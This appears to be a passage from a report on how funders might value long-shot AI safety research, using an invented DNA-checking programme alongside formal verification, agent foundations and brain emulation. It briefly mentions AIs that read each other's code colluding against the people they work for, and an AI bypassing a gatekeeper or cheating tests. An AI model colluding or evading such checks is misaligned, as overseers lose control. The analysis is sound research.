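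Other verified programs have had similar trouble. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, which took ten years to develop. Few people use it, partly because they would have to rewrite applications designed for its popular rival, OpenSSL. CompCert, a verified compiler, is used in a few safety-critical products, but the code it produces runs somewhat slower than code from ordinary compilers at their usual settings.

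Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, said in 2025 that American defence companies had the tools they needed but were well behind in adopting them (Breaking Defense, 2025). A panel at the seL4 Summit described a deadlock in which companies won't invest in the technology until there is a market, the market won't grow until regulators require the technology, and regulators won't require it until it is mature.

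A small tax is therefore not enough for wide adoption. Buyers also need a reason to replace something that already seems to work.

### Cheaper proofs in 2026

AI is now reducing the labour needed for formal verification. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software. One encryption scheme took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20–40 times less labour than verification by hand, but calls this single comparison illustrative. The proofs for that scheme ruled out errors such as reading outside the permitted memory. Unlike seL4's proof, they didn't show that the program computed the right answer.

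Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) set AI a harder task in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. Their system proved all 4,257 target lemmas in Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that share memory. One such lemma can take an expert days to prove. Earlier systems had proved about 12–48% of the theorems in easier collections. But people had already written the statements, and proving a bad statement doesn't correct it. One of Philipp's agents swapped two fields in a formula for encryption keys, and every proof still passed. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged messages with existing software.

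Large programs remain difficult to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that proof effort grows with the square of a program's length. Based on seL4, verifying 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years by hand, or 50 if AI reduced the work by a factor of 40. Even with that reduction, Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 8 million person-years. A developer can avoid most of this work by verifying only the gatekeeper and the software that stops an AI from bypassing it.

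### Four routes to adoption

A safer method is most easily adopted if it is better or cheaper anyway. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls such methods windfalls. Proofs about code, for example, can save time on debugging, and a DARPA official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this more than makes up for their higher initial cost. The case for proofs becomes stronger as AI produces code faster than people can review it. But the argument applies to software that customers want to work, whereas a DNA checker also stops some customers from getting what they want.

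A law or an insurer could also demand the method. Fisher and colleagues expect full proofs to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, liability or insurance requires them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027, may help. The head of the seL4 Foundation told the summit that the draft standard for operating systems now includes formal verification as a way to reduce security risks. The earlier draft would have required makers of verified systems to produce weaker evidence as well. The standard isn't final, and it covers operating systems, not the actions of AI agents.

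American policy is further from requiring proofs. In the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The announced terms don't require any particular alignment method, so an auditor could approve a company that relies entirely on routine post-training. The adoption estimate should rise if the January standards require quantitative guarantees on dangerous tasks.

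Critical-infrastructure and military customers might pay for the method. The US Air Force plans to use formal methods in its MQ-9 Reaper drone programme, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience*. ARIA is also relying on customers like these, and is looking for uses worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Their spending could improve the tools, but a power company that buys a checker for its grid doesn't make an AI developer install one for biology.

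Finally, governments could agree to require it, although ARIA now thinks timely agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these requires a gatekeeper or a proof. A proved checker could count as an independent check, but so could a much cheaper set of tests.

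### Whether one developer would be enough

Some of these obstacles matter less if the whole industry doesn't have to adopt the method. If one developer is well ahead, it will probably build the first highly dangerous AI, so a single decision by its managers to use the method could be enough. The developer might also accept a slow, expensive system for internal work such as alignment research, because it doesn't have to sell that work.

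Developers can also limit the method to dangerous tasks. Fisher and colleagues include "Don't verify all code" among their lessons from past projects, and HACMS left the camera software unverified. If DNA orders make up 1% of an agent's work and checking adds 50% to their cost, the overall cost rises by only 0.5%.

This is a good argument when the danger comes from the leading developer's own AI. It is weaker for misuse, because a terrorist group can choose an agent that has no checker. For DNA, the companies that make synthesis machines may be in a better position than any AI developer to add a checker, since one built into the machine works whichever AI placed the order, but all the main manufacturers would have to install it.

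### Choosing the 40%

The worked example has so far used a guess of 25% for the chance of adoption. The routes to adoption give a more careful estimate. Adoption here means that DNA orders from the leading AI agents have to pass the checker, whether AI developers or synthesis companies install it. The chance for each route is an assumption, conditional on the method working and arriving in time.

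| Route | Chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better or cheaper | 20% | Proof costs are falling, but the checker blocks some useful orders |
| Law or insurer | 10% | Europe is beginning to recognise proofs, but not for AI agents |
| Customers pay for it | 15% | Some already want verified software, mostly in small markets |
| Governments agree on it | 5% | There are only proposals so far |

If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95) = 42%. But a law would also create customers, and a serious accident could open several routes at once. This overlap makes the chance somewhat lower, so 40% is slightly high.

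Past verified software is a rough check on this figure. None of seL4, CompCert, miTLS and HACL* (a cryptography library that Firefox adopted) became the standard choice in its field, but all except miTLS found a lasting use somewhere. The (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) formula used earlier for base rates gives a 17% chance of adoption if only general use counts and 67% if niche use is enough. Four well-known projects are a small sample that probably makes adoption look more likely than it is, but the difference between the two estimates shows how much depends on the definition of adoption.

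The payoff also has to match the definition of use. Suppose use by a single developer has a 60% chance but is worth only $10 billion. A timely success is then worth $6 billion on average, compared with $8 billion for a 40% chance of the full $20 billion. A funder who combined the 60% with the $20 billion would get $12 billion, overstating the $8 billion figure by half.

If the programme has a 35% chance of finishing in time, raising adoption from 25% to 40% increases its net value from $23 million to $44 million. Each percentage point of adoption adds $1.4 million, and the programme breaks even at about 9% adoption.

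The estimate could rise to 60% if a large synthesis company committed in writing to install the checker once it met agreed targets for speed and wrongly blocked orders, or if a law named the method or an equivalent. It should fall to 20% or less if customers would have to replace their existing systems, or if the checker is useless until every developer has it. The need for replacement is also a reason not to apply the 40% to cognitive emulation, which would replace a developer's main product. The estimate should also be lower if the checker would be ready only a few months before the deadline, because that leaves little time to test, buy and install it.

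## Counting partial payoffs and harms

The agent-checking programme has a 10% chance of technical success, so it will probably never produce a working checker. It would still leave behind useful things such as data, software and ten people with unusual training, but it could also do damage. The worked example so far includes $3 million for partial payoffs and $5 million for harms, and both figures are guesses.

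A by-product counts only if it wouldn't have existed anyway. For each thing left behind, the funder should ask who else would have produced it, and when. Suppose the programme measures how thousands of proteins bind, and other laboratories would value the data at $4 million. If there is a 70% chance that a drug company would soon have published equivalent measurements, the programme earns credit for the other 30%, or $1.2 million. (These figures are invented, like the others in the example.)

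### What agent foundations left behind

MIRI has already given up its main research push, and other people have had time to use the results. The best-known result is logical induction, a 2016 method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, such as "the trillionth digit of π is 7". Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that the method treats each statement as a stock, priced so that no reasonably fast trading program with limited losses can make unlimited profits.

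Several theorists have taken up logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on it and calls it the "crown jewel" of its field. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), part of the work on heuristic explanations, discusses it but takes a different approach. Some people who could use it seem not to know about it. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computable set of probabilities can give certainty to every theorem of arithmetic and still obey the usual rules. They are "still unsure" how to define a computable set that learns logic as it goes. Logical induction is an obvious candidate, but they don't cite it.

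Another result concerns programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. It is provable that if a proof of their cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, whenever a statement of that form is provable, its conclusion is provable too, so the proof they need exists.

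Credit for this has to be shared, because the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had described cooperation between programs in 2004, though his method relied on comparing the programs' text. Others have since found a method based on simulating the opponent, which its supporters consider more robust. FairBot also had a poor practical record at first. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top programs ignored their opponents' code.

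Language models may make the theory more relevant. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored over 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. Levine warns that AIs that can read each other this well might also collude against the people they work for.

The clearest use by an AI developer is at Google. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The theory relies on reflective oracles, a device from agent foundations that lets an idealised agent reason about a world containing other agents as capable as itself. The team calls the device "a landmark mathematical construction", but one member also credits game theory from the 1990s and ideas from neuroscience. It is also unclear whether this is a safety benefit, since the team wants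 to make AI better at negotiating and cooperating, which is also a capability.

These uses are real, but nearly all of them are by theorists, and none has yet made a working AI system safer.

### Whether it "failed gracefully"

In *What just happened?*, part of his 2026 retrospective on the alignment field, Richard Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities. Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer who now works on agent foundations, defended MIRI in the discussion of the retrospective for having "the kind of plan that failed gracefully". MIRI's first step was to understand agency, and when that failed it had built nothing dangerous, whereas others spent heavily on systems they didn't understand.

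One critic replied that around 2013 MIRI planned to have a small team build a self-improving AI, and that a former employee later described recruitment for a serious push towards AGI. If the critic is right, the plan was harmless partly because it failed early.

An early contributor, whose work the FairBot paper cites for its main result, loves the field but sees little connection between it and aligning the AIs now being built. Ngo answers such doubts by arguing that physics and biology also looked too messy for simple theories before Newton and Darwin. That may be a reason to keep looking for such a theory, but a funder can't count a theory nobody has found as a partial payoff.

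Ngo's argument that the mathematics itself fails gracefully is convincing, but this only means that failure does little damage, so it adds nothing to the benefits. MIRI also affected AI in ways unrelated to its theorems. According to Ngo's history, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, whose venture firm became an early investor.

### Brain maps and people who move on

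Emulation research has produced more that other scientists can use. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent's brain, yielded useful tools and data, but several of its goals proved harder than expected, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025). *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) forecasts that the cost of mapping a neuron will approach $1 by 2030.

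Most of this would probably exist without emulation grants. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates annual spending at low tens of millions of dollars for emulation and about $500 million for basic neuroscience. It also predicts that AI will redo most of the work. If AGI is five years away, all emulation research before then would bring the first emulation forward by about a month.

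Maps of the brain's reward circuits could be an exception. Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that existing maps of small pieces of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Knowing how these structures work could help developers design reward functions. But a funder can pay for such a map without paying for an emulation.

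The people a project trains are often its most lasting by-product. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was trying to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He left the project in 2012, and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that the problem remains unsolved. Dalrymple now runs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. His work there counts as a payoff of the worm project only if the project made him better at the job or more likely to take it. If Ngo is right about alignment researchers, trained people can also count as a harm.

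### The lesson of Apollo

Some famous examples of technology credited to the Apollo programme existed before it began, including Velcro and Teflon, which dates from 1938. Supporters of expensive research often point to Apollo because it is supposed to have paid for itself in new technology.

The economic studies also need careful reading. In 1971 the Midwest Research Institute estimated that each dollar NASA spent on research returned about seven dollars. But it assumed that NASA's research earned the average return for all American research, so it couldn't show that going to the Moon was an especially good way to get new technology. A later study by Chase Econometrics put the return at 43% a year, but GAO warned in 1977 that the study might overstate the benefits. In *Moonshot* (2023), Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that NASA's spending increased manufacturing in the industries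 that received it, but the effects were about as large as those of other government spending unrelated to research.

NASA commissioned both of the early studies after its budget had begun to fall. Citing by-products to defend a cost is a familiar pattern, though nobody seems to have counted how often supporters do it. Two of the three large programmes compared earlier missed their original goals, and both received evaluations praising what they left behind. A funder can guard against this by asking for a list of expected by-products and the names of likely users before the work starts.

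### Grants can be worth less than nothing

People who favour hits-based giving sometimes compare it to prospecting for gold, where a few sites hold most of the metal. A reader of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* objects that a grant can make a catastrophe more likely, whereas nobody can find a negative amount of gold. The comparison with venture capital has the same flaw, because shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they put in, however much harm the company does to others. The best venture funds can therefore afford more money-losing investments than their rivals, but a funder should copy them only where the worst likely outcome is a wasted grant.

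Ngo's example of a harmful grant is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 in exchange for a board seat. By his account, this was over 20% of all the donations OpenAI ever received. He rejects the defence that OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway, because two groups could each excuse themselves by pointing to the other. That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but a funder estimating consequences still has to subtract what others would have done. It has to be equally strict about benefits and harms, because it is easy to assume that only the harms would have happened without the grant.

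### How safety research can speed up AI

Research on brain-like AGI could reveal how to build it. Byrnes would limit this risk by being selective about which part of the brain people study. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he hopes that scientists will reverse-engineer the cortex, where most learning happens, later rather than sooner. According to a review of that work, he still favours brain maps because they should reveal more about the reward system than about the learning algorithms. This suggests publishing findings about social drives and withholding details that would help a machine learn, which will be hard when a single experiment bears on both.

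Emulation raises the same problem on a larger scale. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a complete emulation would be very valuable, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be bad. Researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole one, and AI companies can use that partial knowledge. If researchers use machine learning to fill the gaps, the result also becomes less human, which weakens the main reason to trust it. The essay allows that brain mapping may be an exception. Schons, who supports emulation, sees an advantage in learning from nature's computational solutions to "deploy them elsewhere".

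*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. The size of the harm depends on how much a day is worth. A funder who would pay $1 billion to delay dangerous AI by a year should count the day as a loss of about $3 million. For a funder who would pay $20 billion for the same delay, the loss is about $55 million, more than half the grant. The estimate is an average, and one important discovery about how brains learn could do far more damage.

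Guaranteed safe AI can help developers more directly. A proof checker gives an AI instant feedback on millions of attempts, which is what developers need to train it. Dalrymple presents this as a benefit in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA will release its tools freely so that the leading companies can use them to improve their models' formal reasoning, and better models will then make the tools more useful. He adds that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But better formal reasoning may also help a model with work unrelated to safety. The added harm is probably small, since AI companies already train models to write proofs and have other checkers.

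### A ledger for the agent-checking programme

The table lists by-products and harms for the invented programme, in millions of dollars. All the figures are assumptions, and each already excludes what would have happened anyway.

| Item | Worst case | Central estimate | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-binding data | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Checking software | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trained researchers | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
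| Record of specifications that failed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Help for someone designing a virus | −30.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Training signal for AI developers | −8.0 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| False confidence in an incomplete checker | −5.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−43.4** | **−2.0** | **6.8** |

The central estimates add up to the $3 million of payoffs and $5 million of harms used so far. The researchers could count as a harm instead of a payoff if most of them went on to make AI more capable. The largest harm comes from the world model, because a model that predicts which proteins let a virus into a cell could help someone make a virus.

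That central estimate of $3 million represents a 10% chance of $30 million in damage. If restricting access to the model cost $500,000 and halved that chance, it would reduce expected harm by $1.5 million. Funders can make the restriction a condition of the grant.

The programme's net value would fall from $44 million to less than $3 million if every item came out at its worst, and rise to about $53 million if every item came out at its best. Neither extreme is likely, but the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

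### When by-products should decide

Even in the best case, the by-products are worth less than the $10 million the programme costs, so they can't justify it by themselves. They should determine a funding decision only if the funder would pay the full price for them alone and couldn't get them more cheaply another way. A map of the brain's reward circuits might pass this test, but theorems from a failed attempt at alignment usually won't.

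By-products are more useful for breaking ties. Suppose two programmes have estimated net values of $44 million and $41 million before counting by-products. The gap is far smaller than the likely error in either estimate, so the funder can reasonably pick the one that would leave better tools.

Harms should carry more weight than the estimate gives them. A plausible harm as large as the main payoff is a reason to refuse a grant or change its terms, even if the rest of the estimate looks good, because a funder can't take back a published discovery.

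## Putting the estimate together

The worked example now has all its inputs. The agent-checking programme has a 10% chance of ever reaching its technical goal, a 35% chance of then finishing before the deadline, and a 40% chance that AI developers or DNA-synthesis companies then adopt the checker:

> 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 1.4%

The total of 1.4% is about 1 in 70. If AI made all of the research three times faster without bringing the deadline forward, the chance of finishing in time would be 62% and the total would be about 2.5%, or 1 in 40. The programme is invented and every input is an assumption, so neither total is an estimate of a real agenda's chance of success.

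### What the grant adds

Without the funder's $10 million grant, the chance of technical success would be 8% and the overall chance would be 1.12%, so the grant accounts for 0.28 percentage points of the 1.4%, or about 1 in 360. At $20 billion for a success, the grant is worth $56 million, or $44 million net. Multiplying the $20 billion by the full 1.4% would credit the grant with $280 million, five times too much.

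The added chance is therefore crucial, but so far it rests on a guess about how much ten people could improve a world model. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested another way to estimate it in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, part of a 2014 series for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He assumes that a problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold, and that nobody knows even roughly how high the threshold is. It is then equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is:

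> P(success by z) = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose an agenda needs between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of effort within that range adds ln 2 ÷ ln 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. At $250,000 per researcher-year, going from 100 to 200 researcher-years costs $25 million. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 costs $2.5 billion for the same increase, which is why small fields can be good value.

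The invented programme would supply 40 researcher-years. Suppose other people have already spent 100 without success and will spend another 200 before the deadline. The failures so far rule out the bottom of the range, so the threshold lies between 100 and 100,000. The grant raises total effort by the deadline from 300 to 340, which adds ln(340/300) ÷ ln(1,000), or 1.8 points. If there is a 50% chance that even 100,000 researcher-years would be enough, this falls to 0.9 points. All of the effort comes before the deadline, so the funder shouldn't also multiply by the 35%. Multiplying by the 40% for adoption leaves a gain of 0.36 points.

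That is close to the 0.28 points in the worked example, but the match is partly luck. If other people's work totaled 1,000 researcher-years by the deadline, the grant would add only 0.11 points. If AI supplied the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years, the grant would add about 0.01 points.

### When the model fails

The upper limit matters less than one might expect. If it were a million researcher-years instead of 100,000, each doubling would still add 6 points. Other assumptions matter more:

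- **Some of the work has a known size.** If an emulation needs at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine mapping, the first few hundred can't finish it.
- **A slow method already exists.** The threshold can't be much higher than the effort that method takes, so the chances bunch up near that point.
- **The goal is impossible or clearly far away.** Cotton-Barratt gives the examples of perpetual motion and sending people to other stars.
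- **The steps have to happen in order.** Doubling the staff then doesn't double the useful effort before the deadline.

The value of success also differs in alignment, where a method that arrives a year sooner is worth little more unless that year gets it in before the deadline. For ordinary research, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) mainly counts the benefit of having a solution sooner. Its example is nuclear fusion. With $5 billion of research a year, a possible benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold, each extra dollar returns about $22.

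Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields also tend to gain about the same amount from each doubling, provided no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. Hits-based funders usually expect such a discovery, so they should apply the model to one agenda at a time.

### Comparing the long shot with a safer grant

Suppose the $10 million could instead pay for better tests of existing AI models, with an 80% chance of reducing risk slightly. Ignoring by-products and harms, the long shot is the better grant if its success would reduce risk more than 0.80 ÷ 0.0028 = 286 times as much. If AI triples the speed of research and the deadline doesn't change, the grant adds about 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and the required ratio falls to 161.

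If the long shot is valued at $20 billion, the better tests are preferable if they are worth more than $70 million. The same comparison works for risk. If an adopted checker would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, the tests only have to cut it by 0.007 points, or 7 in 100,000. That is a small reduction to expect from a good safety test, but it would be very hard to measure whether a test had achieved it.

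Comparing two grants this way avoids having to price a catastrophe. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates relative comparisons as feasible, but estimates of direct risk reduction as feasible only "with effort". Even with a price, choosing between grants can be hard. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, and almost any safety grant would look worthwhile at that price. That figure supports spending far more on AI safety overall, if the spending is effective, but it doesn't show which project to fund.

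### Multiplying too many guesses

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to get through and given each a 50% chance. After Trump had got through four of them, the same method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this case to show how long lists of conditions can mislead, partly because people prefer middling probabilities and don't change their minds enough when they imagine the early stages going well. If Trump had already won several primaries, Silver's original view of him must have been wrong, and the later stages should have looked much easier.

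Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the method is sound if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and he thinks it works much better there than guessing the total. It also makes people think about steps they would otherwise forget. Kaufman is right that the arithmetic isn't a fallacy, but he accepts that it is hard to properly imagine a run of surprises.

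*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is an extreme example of the problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten conditional probabilities, between 16% and 95%, and got 0.4%. Their definition was demanding, requiring AI and robots to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but believed they had avoided the usual mistakes. Even Ege Erdil's relatively late median of 2040 for full automation implies a better than even chance of something similar by 2043, more than a hundred times their estimate. Although 2043 hasn't arrived, 0.4% already looks much too confident.

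The worked example multiplies only three factors, which limits how much errors in them compound. If each factor were a quarter higher, the estimate would roughly double, from 1.4% to 2.7%. With ten factors, the same error in each would raise the estimate ninefold.

### Factors that rise and fall together

Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent, or if each later probability already assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an early and a late deadline are equally likely, and a late one gives researchers more time to work and developers more time to install the checker.

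| Scenario | Technical success | In time | Adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late deadline | 15% | 50% | 50% | 3.75% |
| Early deadline | 5% | 20% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Average | 10% | 35% | 40% | 2.0% |

The three averages are the same as in the worked example, but the total is 2.0% instead of 1.4%, because successes are concentrated in the scenario where everything is easier.

The effect can also go the other way. If rapid progress in AI makes technical success more likely but also brings the deadline forward, the 15% goes with the 20% and the 30%, and the 5% goes with the two 50% figures. The average total is then only 1.1%. Both effects are plausible for a programme that relies on AI to write proofs, so 1.4% is a reasonable compromise.

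A funder can estimate the later factors by asking people to imagine that the checker works and describe how that happened. Someone who pictures a breakthrough in 2029 by a team with excellent AI tools will probably estimate a different chance of adoption than someone who pictures success in 2045.

### Using ranges

The 35% chance of finishing in time comes entirely from cases where the research takes less than its average of 15 years, the deadline is further away than its average of 8 years, or both. A funder who compared only the averages would miss these cases and conclude that the programme must be late.

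The other inputs need ranges too. The table varies one input at a time from a low to a high assumption and keeps the others at their central values. The last input is the share of the programme's chance of success that exists only because of the grant, which is 20% in the worked example (2 of the 10 percentage points).

| Input | Assumed range | Total chance of success | Net value of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
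| Technical success | 5–14% | 0.7–2.0% | $16–66 million |
| Finishing in time | 10–62% | 0.4–2.5% | $4–87 million |
| Adoption | 20–60% | 0.7–2.1% | $16–72 million |
| Share due to the grant | 5–40% | 1.4% | $2–100 million |

Whether the programme finishes in time affects its chance of success most, by a factor of six. The share of any success due to the grant matters even more for the funding decision, but supporters are least likely to discuss it. Finding out who else would fund the work could be more useful than another argument about the chance of technical success.

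The inputs can also vary at the same time. If the first three are independent and each is equally likely to take its low, central or high value, the 27 combinations give totals from 0.1% to 5.2%. The average is still about 1.4%, but the median is 1.0%, and the nine highest totals account for about two-thirds of the average. A funder who cares about expected value should still use the average.

Including the three values for the grant's share gives 81 combinations. The average net value is $48 million, but the net value is negative in 20 of the combinations. So there is about a one in four chance that a funder who knew the true inputs would turn the grant down.

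### The winner's curse

Funders usually compare several proposals and choose the one with the highest estimate, which is often the one whose value was most overestimated. Bidders for a building contract have the same problem, because the company with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if no individual estimate is biased. If three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. The overestimate shrinks only gradually as the options' true values move apart. When they are one unit apart, it is still 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced an earlier figure of 0.22.

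The same effect could explain the agent-checking programme's entire estimated value of $44 million. If a funder compares ten proposals that are all worth nothing, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of $30 million, the highest estimate will be about $46 million on average.

Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad choice. That is right if all the estimates are equally uncertain, because the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But estimates for long shots are usually much rougher than those for routine work. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities that were equally good on average, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate was an uncertain one 93% of the time, and choosing it was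 usually a mistake. Ignoring the uncertain charities and choosing the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives.

The usual remedy is to shrink rougher estimates more, as GiveWell's formula does. In the simulation, this meant multiplying the better estimates by 0.8 and the rougher ones by 0.2. Under the earlier assumptions for GiveWell's formula, the programme's net value would fall from $44 million to $4.4 million.

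That is probably too harsh, because the 10% starting probability already allows for the failure of similar programmes. The curse is also weaker if a few options really are far better than the rest, or if the estimates share errors. For example, a mistaken deadline forecast affects every long shot, so it changes their ranking less.

An easier protection is to have someone else re-estimate the winning proposal's value from scratch, without seeing the first figure. The new estimate will have errors too, but those errors didn't help the proposal win. If the first estimate was $44 million and the new one is $10 million, the funder should give more weight to the new one.

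## Choosing milestones and reading progress

The agent-checking programme's 10% chance of technical success is an estimate made before the work starts, and the funder should be able to improve on it after a year or two. Papers, talks and software won't help much with this, because a busy team produces them whether or not its agenda will work.

A milestone is an observable result, named in advance, that is more likely if the agenda will succeed than if it will not. Its usefulness depends on the ratio between those two probabilities. If p is the chance of success beforehand, a is the chance of seeing the result if the agenda will succeed, and b is the chance of seeing it if the agenda will fail, then:

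> chance after the result = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the team publishes error limits for its model of protein binding, and an outside laboratory then measures 500 pairs of proteins that the team has never seen. The team reaches the milestone if the measurements fall within those limits. The table uses assumed probabilities to compare this milestone with publishing a paper.

| Milestone | Seen if the agenda will succeed | Seen if it will fail | Chance of success if met | If missed |
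|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error limits hold for new proteins | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| The team publishes a paper | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |

Publishing a paper hardly changes the estimated chance that a programme will succeed, although failing to publish one is as bad a sign as missing the harder milestone. Supporters usually have a view about how likely a programme is to reach a milestone if it will eventually succeed, but how likely it is to do so if it will eventually fail matters just as much. One way to estimate the second probability is to check what share of failed programmes in the same field got a similar result.

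Naming the milestone in advance matters too. Suppose a programme could produce any of ten interesting results, each independent of the others and each with the 60% and 20% chances above. If the team picks its milestone afterwards, even a failing programme has an 89% chance of producing at least one, so the result raises the estimate only to 11%.

Two milestones as good as the first would together raise a 10% probability to 50%, but only if the second provides new evidence. A model that predicts 500 pairs well will probably predict the next 500 well too, so a second success of that kind would add little evidence.

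### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that the agency still uses to assess every proposed research programme, according to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. A programme director might put them to the agent-checking team like this:

| Heilmeier's question | What the director would press on |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | "Stop AI agents from ordering dangerous DNA" is an answer. "Formalise safe agency" isn't. |
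| How do people do it today, and where does that fall short? | Which dangerous orders would ordinary testing miss? |
| What is new, and why should it work? | Which condition for success is easier to meet than it was five years ago? |
| Who cares? | Which company would install the checker, and how much would the risk fall? |
| What are the risks? | Could the protein model help someone design a virus? |
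| What will it cost? | The $10 million, and what would users pay to run it? |
| How long will it take? | What are the average and the minimum, and when is the deadline? |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | Do the error limits hold in year two? Can outsiders fool the checker in year four? |

A project's milestones are its exams, which UC Davis' guide for grant applicants, *Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism*, describes as progress checks and a final test of success. AI more capable than people isn't available for the final exam, so the director can ask for a final exam on weaker systems and a list of ways stronger ones might behave differently.

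Heilmeier's list lacks a question about how often a doomed programme would pass the exams. All 150 DARPA programmes in GAO's review finished successfully, but that doesn't show how many were useful.

ARIA's narrow answer to the eighth question is that Safeguarded AI succeeds if it produces credible demonstrations on important systems, and the tools behind them, before it closes at the end of 2027. Its deeper hope is that other people will then build the most important applications. That is a sensible ambition for a public funder, but an exam in 2027 can't test it because those applications would come later.

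### Milestones for each agenda

The milestones below are proposals, and the probabilities are assumptions. To make them comparable, every agenda starts at 10%.

| Agenda | Milestone | Seen if it will succeed / fail | Chance if met | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | A verified controller runs part of a real power grid, and its stated world model matches measurements | 70% / 30% | 21% | Not met; earlier projects verified software on real vehicles |
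| Whole brain emulation | An emulated worm or fly predicts behaviour that nobody fitted it to | 80% / 15% | 37% | Not met |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Researchers trace a human social instinct to a particular circuit | 60% / 30% | 18% | Not met; there are hypotheses |
| Heuristic explanations | An estimator beats sampling on trained networks without running them | 90% / 15% | 40% | Met for wide random networks only |
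| Agent foundations | A theorem predicts something surprising about a trained network, and experiments confirm it | 50% / 10% | 36% | No clear case |
| Cognitive emulation | Outsiders predict from the design which tasks the system will fail | 60% / 20% | 25% | No public test |

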